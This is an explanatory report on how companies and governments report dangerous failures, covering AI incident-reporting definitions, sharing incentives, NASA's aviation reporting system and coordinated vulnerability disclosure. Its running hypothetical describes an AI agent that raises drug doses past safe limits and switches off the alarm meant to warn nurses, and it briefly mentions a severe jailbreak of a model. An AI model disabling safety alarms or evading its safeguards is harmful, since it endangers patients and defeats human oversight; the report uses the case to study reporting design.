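# Trusted testing spaces: how companies and governments report dangerous failures in AI and cyber systems

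## What a trusted testing space is and why companies hesitate to report

A trusted testing space is an arrangement in which companies and public bodies test systems together, or share the results of their own tests, under agreed rules on access, secrecy, legal exposure and follow-up. Versions exist in aviation, software security and banking, and AI companies and governments have more recently begun to build their own.

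Trusted testing spaces exist to make it easier for a company to decide whether to report a dangerous failure, and to whom. Suppose a company has built an AI agent to manage drug infusion pumps, and tests it on a copy of a hospital's network with no patients attached. In 3 of 400 runs, the agent raises a dose past the safe limit and switches off the alarm that would have warned a nurse. On a real ward, that could kill someone. Nobody outside the company knows about the failure. The engineers suspect that the fault lies in the language model, which the company licenses from a developer that also supplies its competitors. The company can tell that developer, the medical device regulator, the hospitals waiting for the product, or its rivals, or it can patch its own product and keep quiet.

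A testing space has four parts, and each affects a company's choice whether to report. The test environment is an isolated place where a failure does no damage, with rules on who may enter it and read the logs. Membership determines who takes part and who receives the findings. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that details of how a company trains its models should go only to government, while test results and records of incidents, including near misses, should also go to other developers and independent experts. The reporting channel sets the format and deadlines for reports and names a recipient. The legal terms determine what recipients may do with a report, and whether a regulator or plaintiff can use it against the company that wrote it. Some older precedents have only the last three parts, such as NASA's reporting system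 for pilots, which covers real flights rather than tests.

### Fatal anomalies and their neighbours

"Fatal anomaly" has no settled meaning in law or engineering. Here it means unexpected behaviour, or a flaw, that could kill people or disable a critical system if it recurred in real use. The pump fault qualifies even though nobody was hurt.

Several established terms overlap with it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when a nurse on a working ward spots the overdose in time. A vulnerability is a weakness in software or hardware that an attacker can exploit; the pump fault would be one if an outsider could trigger it with a crafted message. An AI flaw is a broader term for a condition in an AI system that makes undesirable behaviour possible, whether or not an attacker is involved. "Critical safety incident" is a legal term from SB 53, the 2025 California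 law that requires frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) to report certain events to the state. The law's wording determines which events qualify, so an event that alarms testers may not be one.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) arranges most of these ideas in a sequence. A hazard is a condition inside the system. It becomes a situation when the system interacts with the outside world. An incident is the event that may follow, either a near miss or a harm event. Under a strict reading of these definitions, the pump fault is only a hazard, because the test network had no patients on it. A law that requires companies to report "incidents" can therefore fail to cover the most dangerous flaw a company knows about in its own product.

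Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025, and legislators have not settled the vocabulary either. A year later, the House Science Committee (2026) was working on a version of H.R. 9333, a bill on the voluntary reporting of AI flaws. That version calls for common definitions of nine terms, including "failures", "failure modes", "hazards", "accidents" and "adverse events".

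### Sharing, reporting and responding

People also use "sharing" and "reporting" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) separates the three activities in its title. The Forum is an industry body that runs a voluntary sharing agreement among its members: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

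The Forum defines information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It runs in several directions and doesn't need a defined event to trigger it. Incident reporting is a one-way, formal notice to a government authority that a qualifying incident has occurred, usually required by a law or an order. Incident response is the real-time work of containing the damage and recovering from it, done mostly by the developer's own technical, legal and security staff. The pump company is sharing information when it warns other manufacturers that the model silences alarms, reporting when it notifies the regulator after an overdose on a ward, and responding when it pulls the agent out of a hospital pilot the same night.

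The Forum argues that voluntary channels are better suited to the many anomalies and near misses that fall below the threshold for a formal report. It also warns against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger reporting duties, because companies would then share less. This argument about incentives is sound, but the Forum's members are the companies that would carry the reporting duties, and they benefit from narrow ones. A purely voluntary channel also lets a company decide whether to tell anyone in government about a fatal anomaly found in a test.

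### Seven ways in which reporting systems differ

Wei and Heim's framework is more detailed, with seven dimensions on which reporting systems can differ. The last column of the table applies each one to the pump company.

| Dimension | Options | For the pump company |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or accountability for harm | Will the recipient use the report to prevent an overdose or to penalise the maker? |
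| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Does the report go to a regulator, the model's developer or a neutral body? |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, unless an outsider can trigger the fault |
| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Hazard |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | May the company lawfully stay silent? |
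| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Who learns the company's name? |
| Action after the report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | What happens to the company and to everyone else using the model? |

To build the map, Wei and Heim picked nine US industries with well-established reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They derived the seven dimensions from the literature on those industries and on AI governance. Then they selected reporting systems within the nine industries, classified each one along the dimensions, and looked for common practices that might carry over to AI. This method yields design options with examples, but it does not measure which design prevents the most harm, and Wei and Heim state that they made no full cost-benefit analysis. They also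 exclude security incidents, in which outsiders compromise an AI system, although these are a large part of what companies find when they test AI models.

Reporting systems that pursue both learning and accountability are rare because the two goals call for opposite designs. A company that expects a fine will not volunteer a report to the agency that imposes it. Agencies that cannot punish, with NASA as the standard example, therefore win the trust of people who report more easily. Near misses also matter because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

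The threshold for reporting matters just as much. When US rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects car makers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or were related to safety, and one later recalled vehicles for a problem it had denied. Companies also read exemptions closely. When some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, companies failed to report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap, according to a 2023 study by Kesari, though complaints are an indirect measure.

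### Why companies keep quiet

Fear of litigation is the first reason most accounts give for companies' hesitation to report. During discovery, a stage of a US lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents. A bereaved family's lawyer would ask for a candid report on the pump fault, with dates, causes and the names of those who knew. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, spent eight years hoping that companies would contribute their own records. He writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) that they have not done so because the companies that best understand a failure also have the most to lose from writing it down. In March 2026, a jury returned a verdict against Meta and Google in a trial over social media addiction, with some two thousand other lawsuits waiting on the outcome. McGregor sees the verdict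 as a sign that US courts now treat software as a product that can be defective.

McGregor's account rests on experience rather than measurement. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if the reports were protected from discovery. This is consistent with his account, although the survey records the stated intentions of individuals rather than companies. Such protection can also keep injured people from obtaining documents they need for a lawsuit. Wei and Heim describe manufacturers that have used broad protective orders and confidential settlements to hide defects from the public. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to liability, which would make a company's own product safer but would not improve other companies' products.

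Companies also worry about regulators, since a voluntary disclosure may lead to an investigation or create a duty to report. Their worries about rivals and publicity overlap, because bad news about one company's product helps rivals sell theirs. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) begins with cases in which the recipient failed to keep reported information secret. In January 2003 a British security firm, NGSS, accused CERT, the US government-sponsored centre for reporting internet security problems, of telling third parties about vulnerabilities NGSS had reported, and broke off relations. In another case a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details on a public mailing list.

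Companies have a reason for silence even when nobody sues, leaks or gloats. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, set all of those dangers aside and modelled two firms that care only about their own costs. Each firm chooses how much to spend on security, x, and what portion of its security knowledge to share, θ, a number between 0 and 1. A firm's chance of a breach falls with its own spending and with whatever the other firm shares. Each firm minimises the expected loss from a breach plus its spending. In the simplest version, where a partner's shared effort substitutes exactly for a firm's own, the first firm ends up spending

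x₁ = (x₁\* − θ₂x₂\*) / (1 − θ₁θ₂),

where the starred terms are what each firm would spend alone.

In a made-up example, two firms would each spend 100 on security if they worked alone. If both share half of what they know, each can spend about 67 and be just as secure, because the other's effort supplies the remaining 33. If the first firm then stops sharing while the second continues, the second must go back to spending 100. Half of that still protects the first firm, which now spends only 50. Sharing more never lowers a firm's own costs in this model, so the only stable outcome is that neither firm shares anything and both spend 100. Gordon and colleagues prove the result for a wider class of cases. They also propose a solution in which the sharing body charges each member for the losses that other members suffer and pays back a fixed subsidy. The body would need to verify every loss and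 know each firm's chance of a breach, which would be hard for a group of competitors. Their evidence on actual behaviour was thin but discouraging. In a 2002 magazine survey, about 48% of respondents said that their company notified no one after a security incident.

Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful result by adding customers. Their two firms first choose security investment, t, and a level of sharing, s, and then compete on price. The shift in demand for firm i's product is

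Bᵢ = tᵢ − αtⱼ + d·tⱼsⱼ − g(sᵢ, sⱼ).

A firm gains customers through its own investment and loses some to a rival that invests (α is a fraction below one). It gains d·tⱼsⱼ when the rival shares, because customers trust the whole industry more, and it pays a leakage cost, g, which grows with its own sharing. If d is positive and large enough, sharing by one firm encourages sharing by the other, and larger firms and firms in more competitive industries share more. Competition has this effect in the model because sharing raises demand for the rival's product, so the rival has less need to cut its prices, which helps most where price competition is fiercest. If d is negative, neither firm shares. Even when d is large enough to encourage sharing, the firms share less than would be best for society, since neither counts the full benefit to its competitor or to customers.

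The outcome then depends on d, which nobody has measured for AI. A hospital that learns that three suppliers exchange reports of dangerous failures may trust all three more, or it may put off buying any AI agent. Membership rules can solve part of the free-riding problem even if d is unknown. Kolt and colleagues propose reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute information receive any. This excludes companies that share nothing, but it does less to stop a member from sharing its trivial findings and withholding the serious one.

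### A worked example of the choice

A single inequality can hold most of these pressures. Suppose a company reports a finding only if

b + pS > L + C.

Here b is the value of what the company learns in return, and p is the chance that the failure comes out even if the company says nothing. S is the extra cost to the company if a failure it hid comes out, L is the legal cost of reporting, and C is the competitive cost. The figures that follow are illustrative, in arbitrary units, and are not estimates for any real company.

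Let b = 1, p = 0.3, S = 10, L = 5 and C = 1. Reporting is worth 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 to the company and costs it 5 + 1 = 6, so it stays silent. If a legal protection cuts L to 2, the cost falls to 3 and the company reports. If L stays at 5 but inspections raise p to 0.6, the value of reporting rises to 7 and the company also reports. With the other figures fixed, the company reports once L drops below 3 or p rises above 0.5. Better feedback could also lead it to report, but b would have to more than triple. Feedback could be that valuable. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic rebuilt its whole safeguard architecture after work with the US and British governments exposed a severe jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules.

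Lawmakers can change more than one term at once. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, an independent bill tracker, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in the U.S. Congress in June 2026, would fine developers up to $2 million per violation for failing to report, which raises S, and would shield the reports from public disclosure, which lowers L.

The inequality has two weaknesses as a guide to policy. First, it doesn't account for the company's partial control over p. Heavier penalties for concealment give a company reason to report, but also reason to keep fewer records or skip a test that might reveal a serious danger. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms that fear litigation deliberately document less. Second, b counts only what the reporting company gains. It leaves out patients in hospitals that use a competitor's pump, who may have the most to gain from the report.

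### Five questions for any arrangement

Arrangements for reporting dangerous failures differ mainly on five questions, which apply both to a pilot's report to NASA and to a government test of an unreleased AI model.

1. Who holds the report? A regulator, a neutral agency, a trade body and a competitor each give the company different reasons for caution.
2. What is reportable? The wording decides whether a hazard found in an isolated test counts, or only an event that hurt someone.
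3. What protects the reporter? Protection may cover fines, discovery, public-records requests or the reporter's name, and an arrangement that covers one of these can leave the others open.
4. What comes back to others? A report that stays in the recipient's files may satisfy a legal duty, but it does nothing for the next hospital.
5. Who can check that reports are complete? Wei and Heim's seven dimensions include audits only as something a recipient may do once a report has arrived, and the pump company's silence would leave an auditor with no report to start from.

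## Aviation: confidential reports to NASA

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a voluntary scheme through which pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew in the United States report unsafe events and hazards to NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates these people and can punish them, pays for the scheme, but NASA handles the reports. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, and railways, hospitals and fire services have set up schemes modelled on it.

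### The crash behind the system

On 1 December 1974, high crosswinds stopped landings at Washington National Airport, and TWA Flight 514 headed for Dulles instead. The aircraft was 44 miles from Dulles, in bad weather, when a controller cleared it for the approach. The crew thought this meant they could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, a minimum altitude that applied only to a later part of the route. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, Virginia, at about 1,670 feet, and all 92 people on board died.

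The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and is separate from the FAA. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) attributes the descent to a misunderstanding. The captain believed a controller would clear him without an altitude limit only if an unrestricted descent was safe. The controllers believed the crew was navigating for itself and was responsible for avoiding the ground. The NTSB also faulted the captain, because a closer look at his chart would have shown that 1,800 feet was too low.

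Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, the pilots reported the incident to United's new internal reporting programme. The airline then warned its own pilots, but no channel existed for passing the warning to TWA.

NASA presents the crash as a failure to share information, but the NTSB was more critical of the FAA. Both the US Air Force and TWA had already told the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase "cleared for the approach". FAA witnesses testified that they knew of no potential misunderstanding, but the NTSB did not accept this. It found that the FAA had known about the problem for several years, and listed the agency's failure to act as a contributing factor. A national reporting system could have passed United's warning to TWA's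 pilots without making the FAA clarify its procedures.

The FAA started a reporting programme on 30 April 1975. It soon recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from reporting, so it asked NASA to take over the reports. NASA had no enforcement role and wanted the data for its research on human error. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and NASA began taking reports on 15 April 1976. A committee of representatives from across aviation advised on the design, and NASA gives its members much of the credit for persuading their unions and colleagues to use the system.

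### One report, from filing to bulletin

Suppose a first officer mishears an instruction and descends 500 feet below her assigned altitude. No other aircraft is near, and nobody is hurt. She fills in NASA's form for pilots, online or on postage-free paper, and describes what happened in her own words. A strip at the top of the form holds her name and contact details.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next. NASA stamps the report with the date and time, and two analysts read it within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They first check for crimes and accidents, which the system excludes. NASA sends a report of a crime to the Justice Department and the FAA, and a report of an accident to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's name still attached. The first officer's report describes neither, so it stays with NASA.

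The analysts give every report a broad category and group together reports of the same event. They choose a minority for closer study and may telephone the reporter, for example to ask a first officer what led her to mishear an instruction. They then remove every detail that could identify the reporter or anyone she mentioned, code the report with a standard vocabulary, and check the coding before the report enters a public database. The FAA's *Business Rules* for its copy of the database puts the share of reports that enter the public database at under 20%. AOPA, the association of private aircraft owners and pilots, put the share that enter the online database at about 7%.

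NASA sends the identification strip back to the first officer as a receipt, keeps no copy, and destroys the original report. She then holds the only proof that she filed it. This protects her even if someone later demands NASA's records, but it also means NASA can no longer contact her or check her account.

If a report points to a hazard that other crews may meet, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it, but cannot order them to act. Urgent matters go out as Alert Bulletins and lesser ones as For Your Information Notices, and NASA discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly call. After a 2023 notice about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, an airport representative replied that staff would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Another notice that year led an FAA office to discover that its chart for controllers and a published navigation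 chart gave different directions for the same holding pattern, in which aircraft circle while they wait. As in the TWA crash, pilots and controllers believed different things.

Other crews learn of the first officer's mistake mainly through the database and CALLBACK, a monthly bulletin of report excerpts that NASA has published since 1979. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), an anniversary issue of CALLBACK, says the bulletin gets over 1.5 million reads a year and gives totals to date of more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts. NASA says it usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, but it received 8,846 in February 2026, slightly over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots.

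NASA issued 36 alerts that February, or one for every 246 reports. In its first three months, the system received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alerts, or one for every 11 reports, according to an early review, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The FAA and others responded to 108 of those alerts. The alert rate could have fallen because more of today's reports describe familiar mistakes or because analysts now have less time for each report, but the counts don't show which.

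### What the protection covers

The first officer has two protections. One is the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* rule, 14 CFR 91.25, which bars the agency from using a report to NASA, or any information derived from it, in an enforcement action unless the information concerns an accident or a crime.

The regulation does not help if the FAA learns of the descent in another way, for example from radar. The second protection, in an advisory circular, FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), covers that case. The FAA treats the filing of a report as a sign of a constructive attitude. It may still find that the first officer broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

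- The violation was inadvertent, not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an FAA action showing that she lacks the qualifications or competence for her certificate.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules, in any earlier enforcement action, during the five years before the event.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

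She meets the last condition by producing the returned strip. Under the third condition, the finding matters even without a penalty, because a second violation within five years would not qualify for the waiver. The waiver also has less legal force than the ban on using reports, since the FAA states in the circular that the circular's contents do not have the force of law. Neither text protects her from discipline by her employer or from a private lawsuit. In those cases, her protection is that NASA has no identifiable record to hand over.

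NASA assured participants that ASRS had never breached a reporter's identity, a statement AOPA quoted when the system had received more than one million reports. The FAA stated in 2021 that no breach of confidentiality had occurred under NASA's management. Both agencies have an interest in the system's reputation, but their claims are still credible because a pilot whose name had leaked would have had good reason to complain publicly, and so would her union.

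A pilot's identity is easier to keep confidential than a company's. The first officer is one of thousands who could have made the same mistake, but the technical details in a report on a drug-pump agent might be enough to identify its maker. Aviation has faced a milder form of this problem. According to the FAA, the database left out the make and model of aircraft until 1995, which protected reporters better but also concealed which aircraft had the fault. SAFE, a reporting exchange for AI companies, copies NASA's model, though critics dispute the analogy with aviation.

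### What the reports can and cannot show

ASRS reports are good evidence that a hazard may exist, but they don't reliably show how common it is. If several crews independently describe the same misleading taxiway sign, the airport has good reason to inspect it. The inspection still matters because NASA doesn't verify the reports, and crews can misremember what happened. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures.

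Frequency is a harder problem. If N events occur and crews report a share q of them, NASA receives

R = qN

reports, and it knows only R. In a made-up example, 1,000 altitude errors occur in one year and crews report 20% of them, which gives 200 reports. The next year only 800 occur, but crews report 30%, which gives 240. Reports have risen by a fifth while errors have fallen by a fifth. NASA uses altitude errors in its own warning about statistics. It receives several thousand such reports a year, and cannot tell whether they make up more than half of all altitude errors or a much smaller share.

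Because of the waiver, a pilot who thinks radar has caught her mistake gains more from filing than one who noticed a hazard but broke no rule, so the reports probably also overrepresent mistakes that the FAA might detect. The FAA acknowledges that some people report to limit the consequences of a violation, though it considers this increasingly rare. Traffic also affects the totals. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, which NASA attributes to the pandemic's effect on operations.

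Nobody can check whether ASRS receives reports of every event, because no list exists of the events that crews chose not to report. Researchers can estimate reporting rates for some narrow types of event. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Those reports came from the main source and at least ten others, including air traffic staff, who added detail about collisions that others had already reported.

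### Reporting inside airlines

Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary reporting programmes that the FAA runs for different groups of aviation workers. The programmes inside airlines are closer to the situation of an AI developer, which employs the people who find a fault, keeps the records and sells the product. In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report to their own company, and a three-member committee reviews each report. The members represent management, the employees (usually through their union) and the FAA.

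The committee decides by consensus, which under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) means that every member can accept a decision in the interest of safety, even if some do not think it is the best one. If members cannot agree on a report that involves an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept the report. That member must attend when a report involves crime, alcohol, drugs, falsification or reckless conduct.

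An accepted ASAP report protects an employee more than the NASA waiver does, because the FAA takes no action on the violation. In return, the employee must complete any corrective action the committee sets, such as retraining. Otherwise, the employee loses the protection and the FAA may investigate. ASAP reverses part of NASA's design by including the regulator in the review. Employees accept this because the FAA has limited its own power in advance through a written agreement with the airline and usually the union.

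The company has more freedom than its employees. When the committee recommends a change to the company's own procedures, management may adopt, modify or decline it. The programme's manager must record the reason for any refusal, so the committee, including its FAA member, can at least see it. Under a separate policy, the FAA forgoes enforcement when a company detects its own violation, discloses it and promptly corrects the cause. This policy is the closest match in aviation to the choice facing the pump company.

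NASA considers companies' own reporting programmes useful, but warns that concerns about liability and competition still discourage reporting, even with limited immunity. If a company doesn't share its reports, the rest of the industry learns nothing from them, as happened with United's warning in 1974. Most airline programmes support sharing their reports with ASRS, and NASA accepts them electronically in bulk.

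A second type of programme, Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), collects data without anyone having to file a report. An airline gathers data from the recorders on routine flights, and software flags flights that exceed set limits, for example by approaching the runway too fast. Under 14 CFR 13.401, the FAA cannot use data from an approved programme in enforcement against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Because FOQA covers routine flights whether or not the crew noticed a problem, an airline can calculate how often a problem occurs, which it can't do from ASRS reports. The recordings don't show why a crew flew too fast, so airlines need both kinds of information. The pump company's test logs are more like flight data than pilots' reports because they give a failure rate, though only for the conditions the engineers chose to test.

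Airlines that give such material to the FAA also worry about public-records requests. Under 14 CFR Part 193, the FAA can designate a programme as protected and then withhold what companies and employees voluntarily submit to it. The agency may still disclose material in some circumstances, such as to correct a safety problem or support a criminal investigation. Part 193 restricts only what the FAA may release, so airlines still fear that a plaintiff could ask a court for the airline's own copy through discovery.

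The FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) in 2007 to pool airlines' ASAP reports and flight data. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, analyses the pooled data. An airline can compare its own record with the combined figures but can't see a competitor's raw records. Pooling can reveal a hazard that looks like an isolated event to each airline, such as a runway approach that causes trouble for several of them.

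### Has any of this reduced accidents?

There is good evidence that these programmes lead to repairs, but only weak evidence that they reduce accidents. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that fatal airline crashes are so rare that a change in their rate may reveal little about a new programme for years. Aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades, and there was no similar country-sized group without reporting to serve as a control.

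NASA credits ASRS with a key part in crew resource management, a method of training crews to communicate and share decisions, and with considerable input to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. Both changes could plausibly have reduced deaths, but this is NASA's own account of ASRS's role, and each change had other sources. The early research on ASAP does not show whether reporting reduced deaths either. FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees* describes a Sandia Laboratories study from May 2000 that examined how the committees reached decisions, at a time when the programme covered only one airline's pilots.

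A fall in the number of reports doesn't necessarily mean that safety has improved. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* records 2,079 reports from charter operators on 1,458 events. The Foundation took the decline in reports as an encouraging sign that safety measures were working, but planned to watch for "Reporting Fatigue", in which people stop filing.

The Foundation was more careful in its *ACSF ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026), concluding that its data can show where risk is concentrated but not yet how much risk has changed. It made an exception for its two largest categories, altitude errors and aircraft passing too close to each other, because hundreds of reports a year seemed enough to make their trends meaningful. A large number of reports reduces random noise but does not correct for changes in how willing crews are to report, so even those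 trends need to be checked against flight data or radar.

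## Software: coordinated disclosure and its failures

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means telling a product's maker about a vulnerability privately, so that a fix can be ready before the public learns the details. Unlike a pilot who reports her own mistake to NASA, the reporter is usually an outsider who has found a fault in someone else's product and may publish it whether or not the maker agrees.

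### From the Morris worm to fixed deadlines

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet. It got in by exploiting flaws in common Unix software and guessing weak passwords. It slowed or disabled an estimated 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of those connected. Programmers soon worked out how to stop it but had trouble telling anyone, because many sites had disconnected from the network and lost their email. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, published by CERT/CC, the centre has coordinated vulnerability reports since it opened in 1988.

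In its early years, CERT/CC generally withheld details until makers had fixes. Many researchers thought this gave makers no urgent reason to fix flaws, since outsiders could not read about them. Some posted details straight to Bugtraq, a public mailing list that began in 1993. This "full disclosure" got makers' attention, but it informed attackers at the same time. As a compromise, CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq that from 9 October that year it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day period but allows earlier or later publication in special cases, such as active attacks or a flaw that can only be fixed by changing a technical standard.

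Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to find vulnerabilities in widely used software, including its competitors', chose a disclosure deadline of 90 days. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers and passes them to makers, generally allowed 120. According to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022), the programme cut this to between 30 and 90 days for flaws that a maker had already tried and failed to patch. All these deadlines are judgements about how quickly makers can fix flaws.

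### One report, from discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher finds that a crafted network message lets an outsider change the dose on an infusion pump. The flaw is in a communications library that the pump's maker licensed from another company. Nobody has been harmed, but the flaw is still reportable because an attacker could use it.

She normally writes to the pump's maker first. If the maker doesn't answer, or she suspects other products share the fault, she can ask CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes what happens next. Staff try to verify the report and decide whether to take it on. They turn away some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack time. If they accept the report, they contact the maker and plan to publish 45 days after their first attempt at contact, so a maker gains no extra time by ignoring the message. The maker's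 engineers then check whether the report is accurate.

Next, the library's author must write the fix, and somebody must work out which other pumps, monitors and ventilators contain the library. The manufacturers of those devices then agree on an embargo, a period when they all keep the vulnerability secret while they write and test patches. The main penalty for breaking an embargo is exclusion from the next one.

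On the agreed day, the makers release their patches and CERT/CC publishes a note that credits the researcher, unless she prefers otherwise. The flaw also receives a record in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, as a CERT/CC flowchart shows, so rival manufacturers learn as much as customers do. Unlike NASA, CERT/CC has to name the makers and their products, because hospitals need to know which pumps to patch.

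Coordinated disclosure covers only flaws that outsiders find or that makers choose to announce. The pump company whose own tests showed 3 overdoses in 400 runs could repair its agent without telling anyone, and no deadline would apply. Public catalogues can't show how many vulnerabilities companies fix this way.

### Why a deadline makes a maker act

Before Project Zero existed, its researchers spent more than a decade letting makers choose the date of publication. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some never came. The maker's incentives explain why. Let F be the cost of a fast fix and D the damage to the maker if the flaw becomes public while still unfixed. Let r be the chance that somebody else finds the flaw and exposes it in the meantime. Without a deadline, a maker that counts only its own costs hurries if

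rD > F.

A deadline makes exposure certain unless the maker fixes the flaw in time, so the maker hurries if the loss from exposure (D) is greater than the cost of a prompt fix (F). Suppose that D is 10, F is 2, and the chance of exposure without a deadline (r) is 10%. Without a deadline, the maker waits because its expected loss is 1, which is less than the cost of 2. A deadline raises the expected loss to 10, so the maker starts on the fix.

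By July 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 vulnerabilities with a 90-day deadline, and software makers had fixed 95.5% of them within the deadline, including any extensions. One maker's response to comparable reports became 40% faster over seven years. These are Project Zero's own figures about its policy, without a comparison group, and makers were also improving for other reasons. Part of the gain may also have come from delaying other researchers' reports, since Project Zero acknowledges that some makers dealt with its reports before others that had no deadline.

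One objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that it helps criminals. Project Zero answered that its reports usually cover only one part of a working attack, and that anyone able to supply the other parts could probably find a substitute for the published one. This is plausible for a phone or browser with several layers of defence, but less reassuring for a medical device, where one flaw may be enough for an attack.

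Project Zero has changed its disclosure rule several times, mostly to adjust how long it waits after a fix before publishing. ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* covered the 2020 change, and Project Zero's *90+30 policy* sets out the rule that replaced it in 2021. The last column of the table shows when the public would read about a flaw that the software's maker fixed on day 47.

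| Rule from | Time of publication | If the fix arrives on day 47 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Once fixed, or at 90 days | About day 47 |
| 2020 | 90 days, fixed or not | Day 90 |
| 2021 | 30 days after a timely fix, or at 90 days without one | Day 77 |
| 13 November 2026 | 90 days, fixed or not | Day 90 |
| 2 February 2027 | 60 days, fixed or not | Day 60 |
| 3 January 2028 | 30 days, fixed or not | Day 30, before the fix |

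AI prompted the latest changes. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argues that language models help attackers find the same flaws sooner and work out an attack from a patch almost immediately, so a month of silence after a patch no longer protects users. Her team also finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and has no time to negotiate over each one. In the inequality, r has risen. This gives a well-informed maker more reason to hurry even without a deadline, but it also puts users in more danger each day of an embargo.

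There is some evidence for the rise. Google's *Expanding Transparency* records 15 times as many duplicate vulnerability reports as in 2023, but these come from people who chose to tell Google, so they are only an indirect sign of what attackers know. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a more direct case from 2026, in which a researcher negotiated a five-day embargo with distributors of the Linux operating system. Within hours, others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it, before any distributor had a patch ready.

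Vendors told Project Zero that sudden cuts to patch deadlines would leave users exposed while companies rebuilt their repair processes, and that some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they knew they would miss. The cuts therefore come in stages. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects software maintainers to burn out and give up.

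AI companies have adopted different rules for disclosing the flaws that their models find in other people's software. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves timelines open-ended by default. From January 2027, Anthropic will give software makers 30 days before disclosing serious flaws and 45 days before disclosing others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. It will negotiate deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. Project Zero rarely allows exceptions and ignores severity, because a flaw's severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic's exception seems better suited to hospitals, which have to test a pump's new software before using it on patients.

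### Many makers and one secret

Art Manion, who led vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told the US Senate in *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2018) that disclosure between one researcher and one maker was largely a solved problem, but disclosure among many makers was not. He advised coordinators to follow the supply chain, first telling the companies that created the faulty component and then those that build it into their products. In rare and serious cases, coordinators also tell the operators of services that everyone else relies on.

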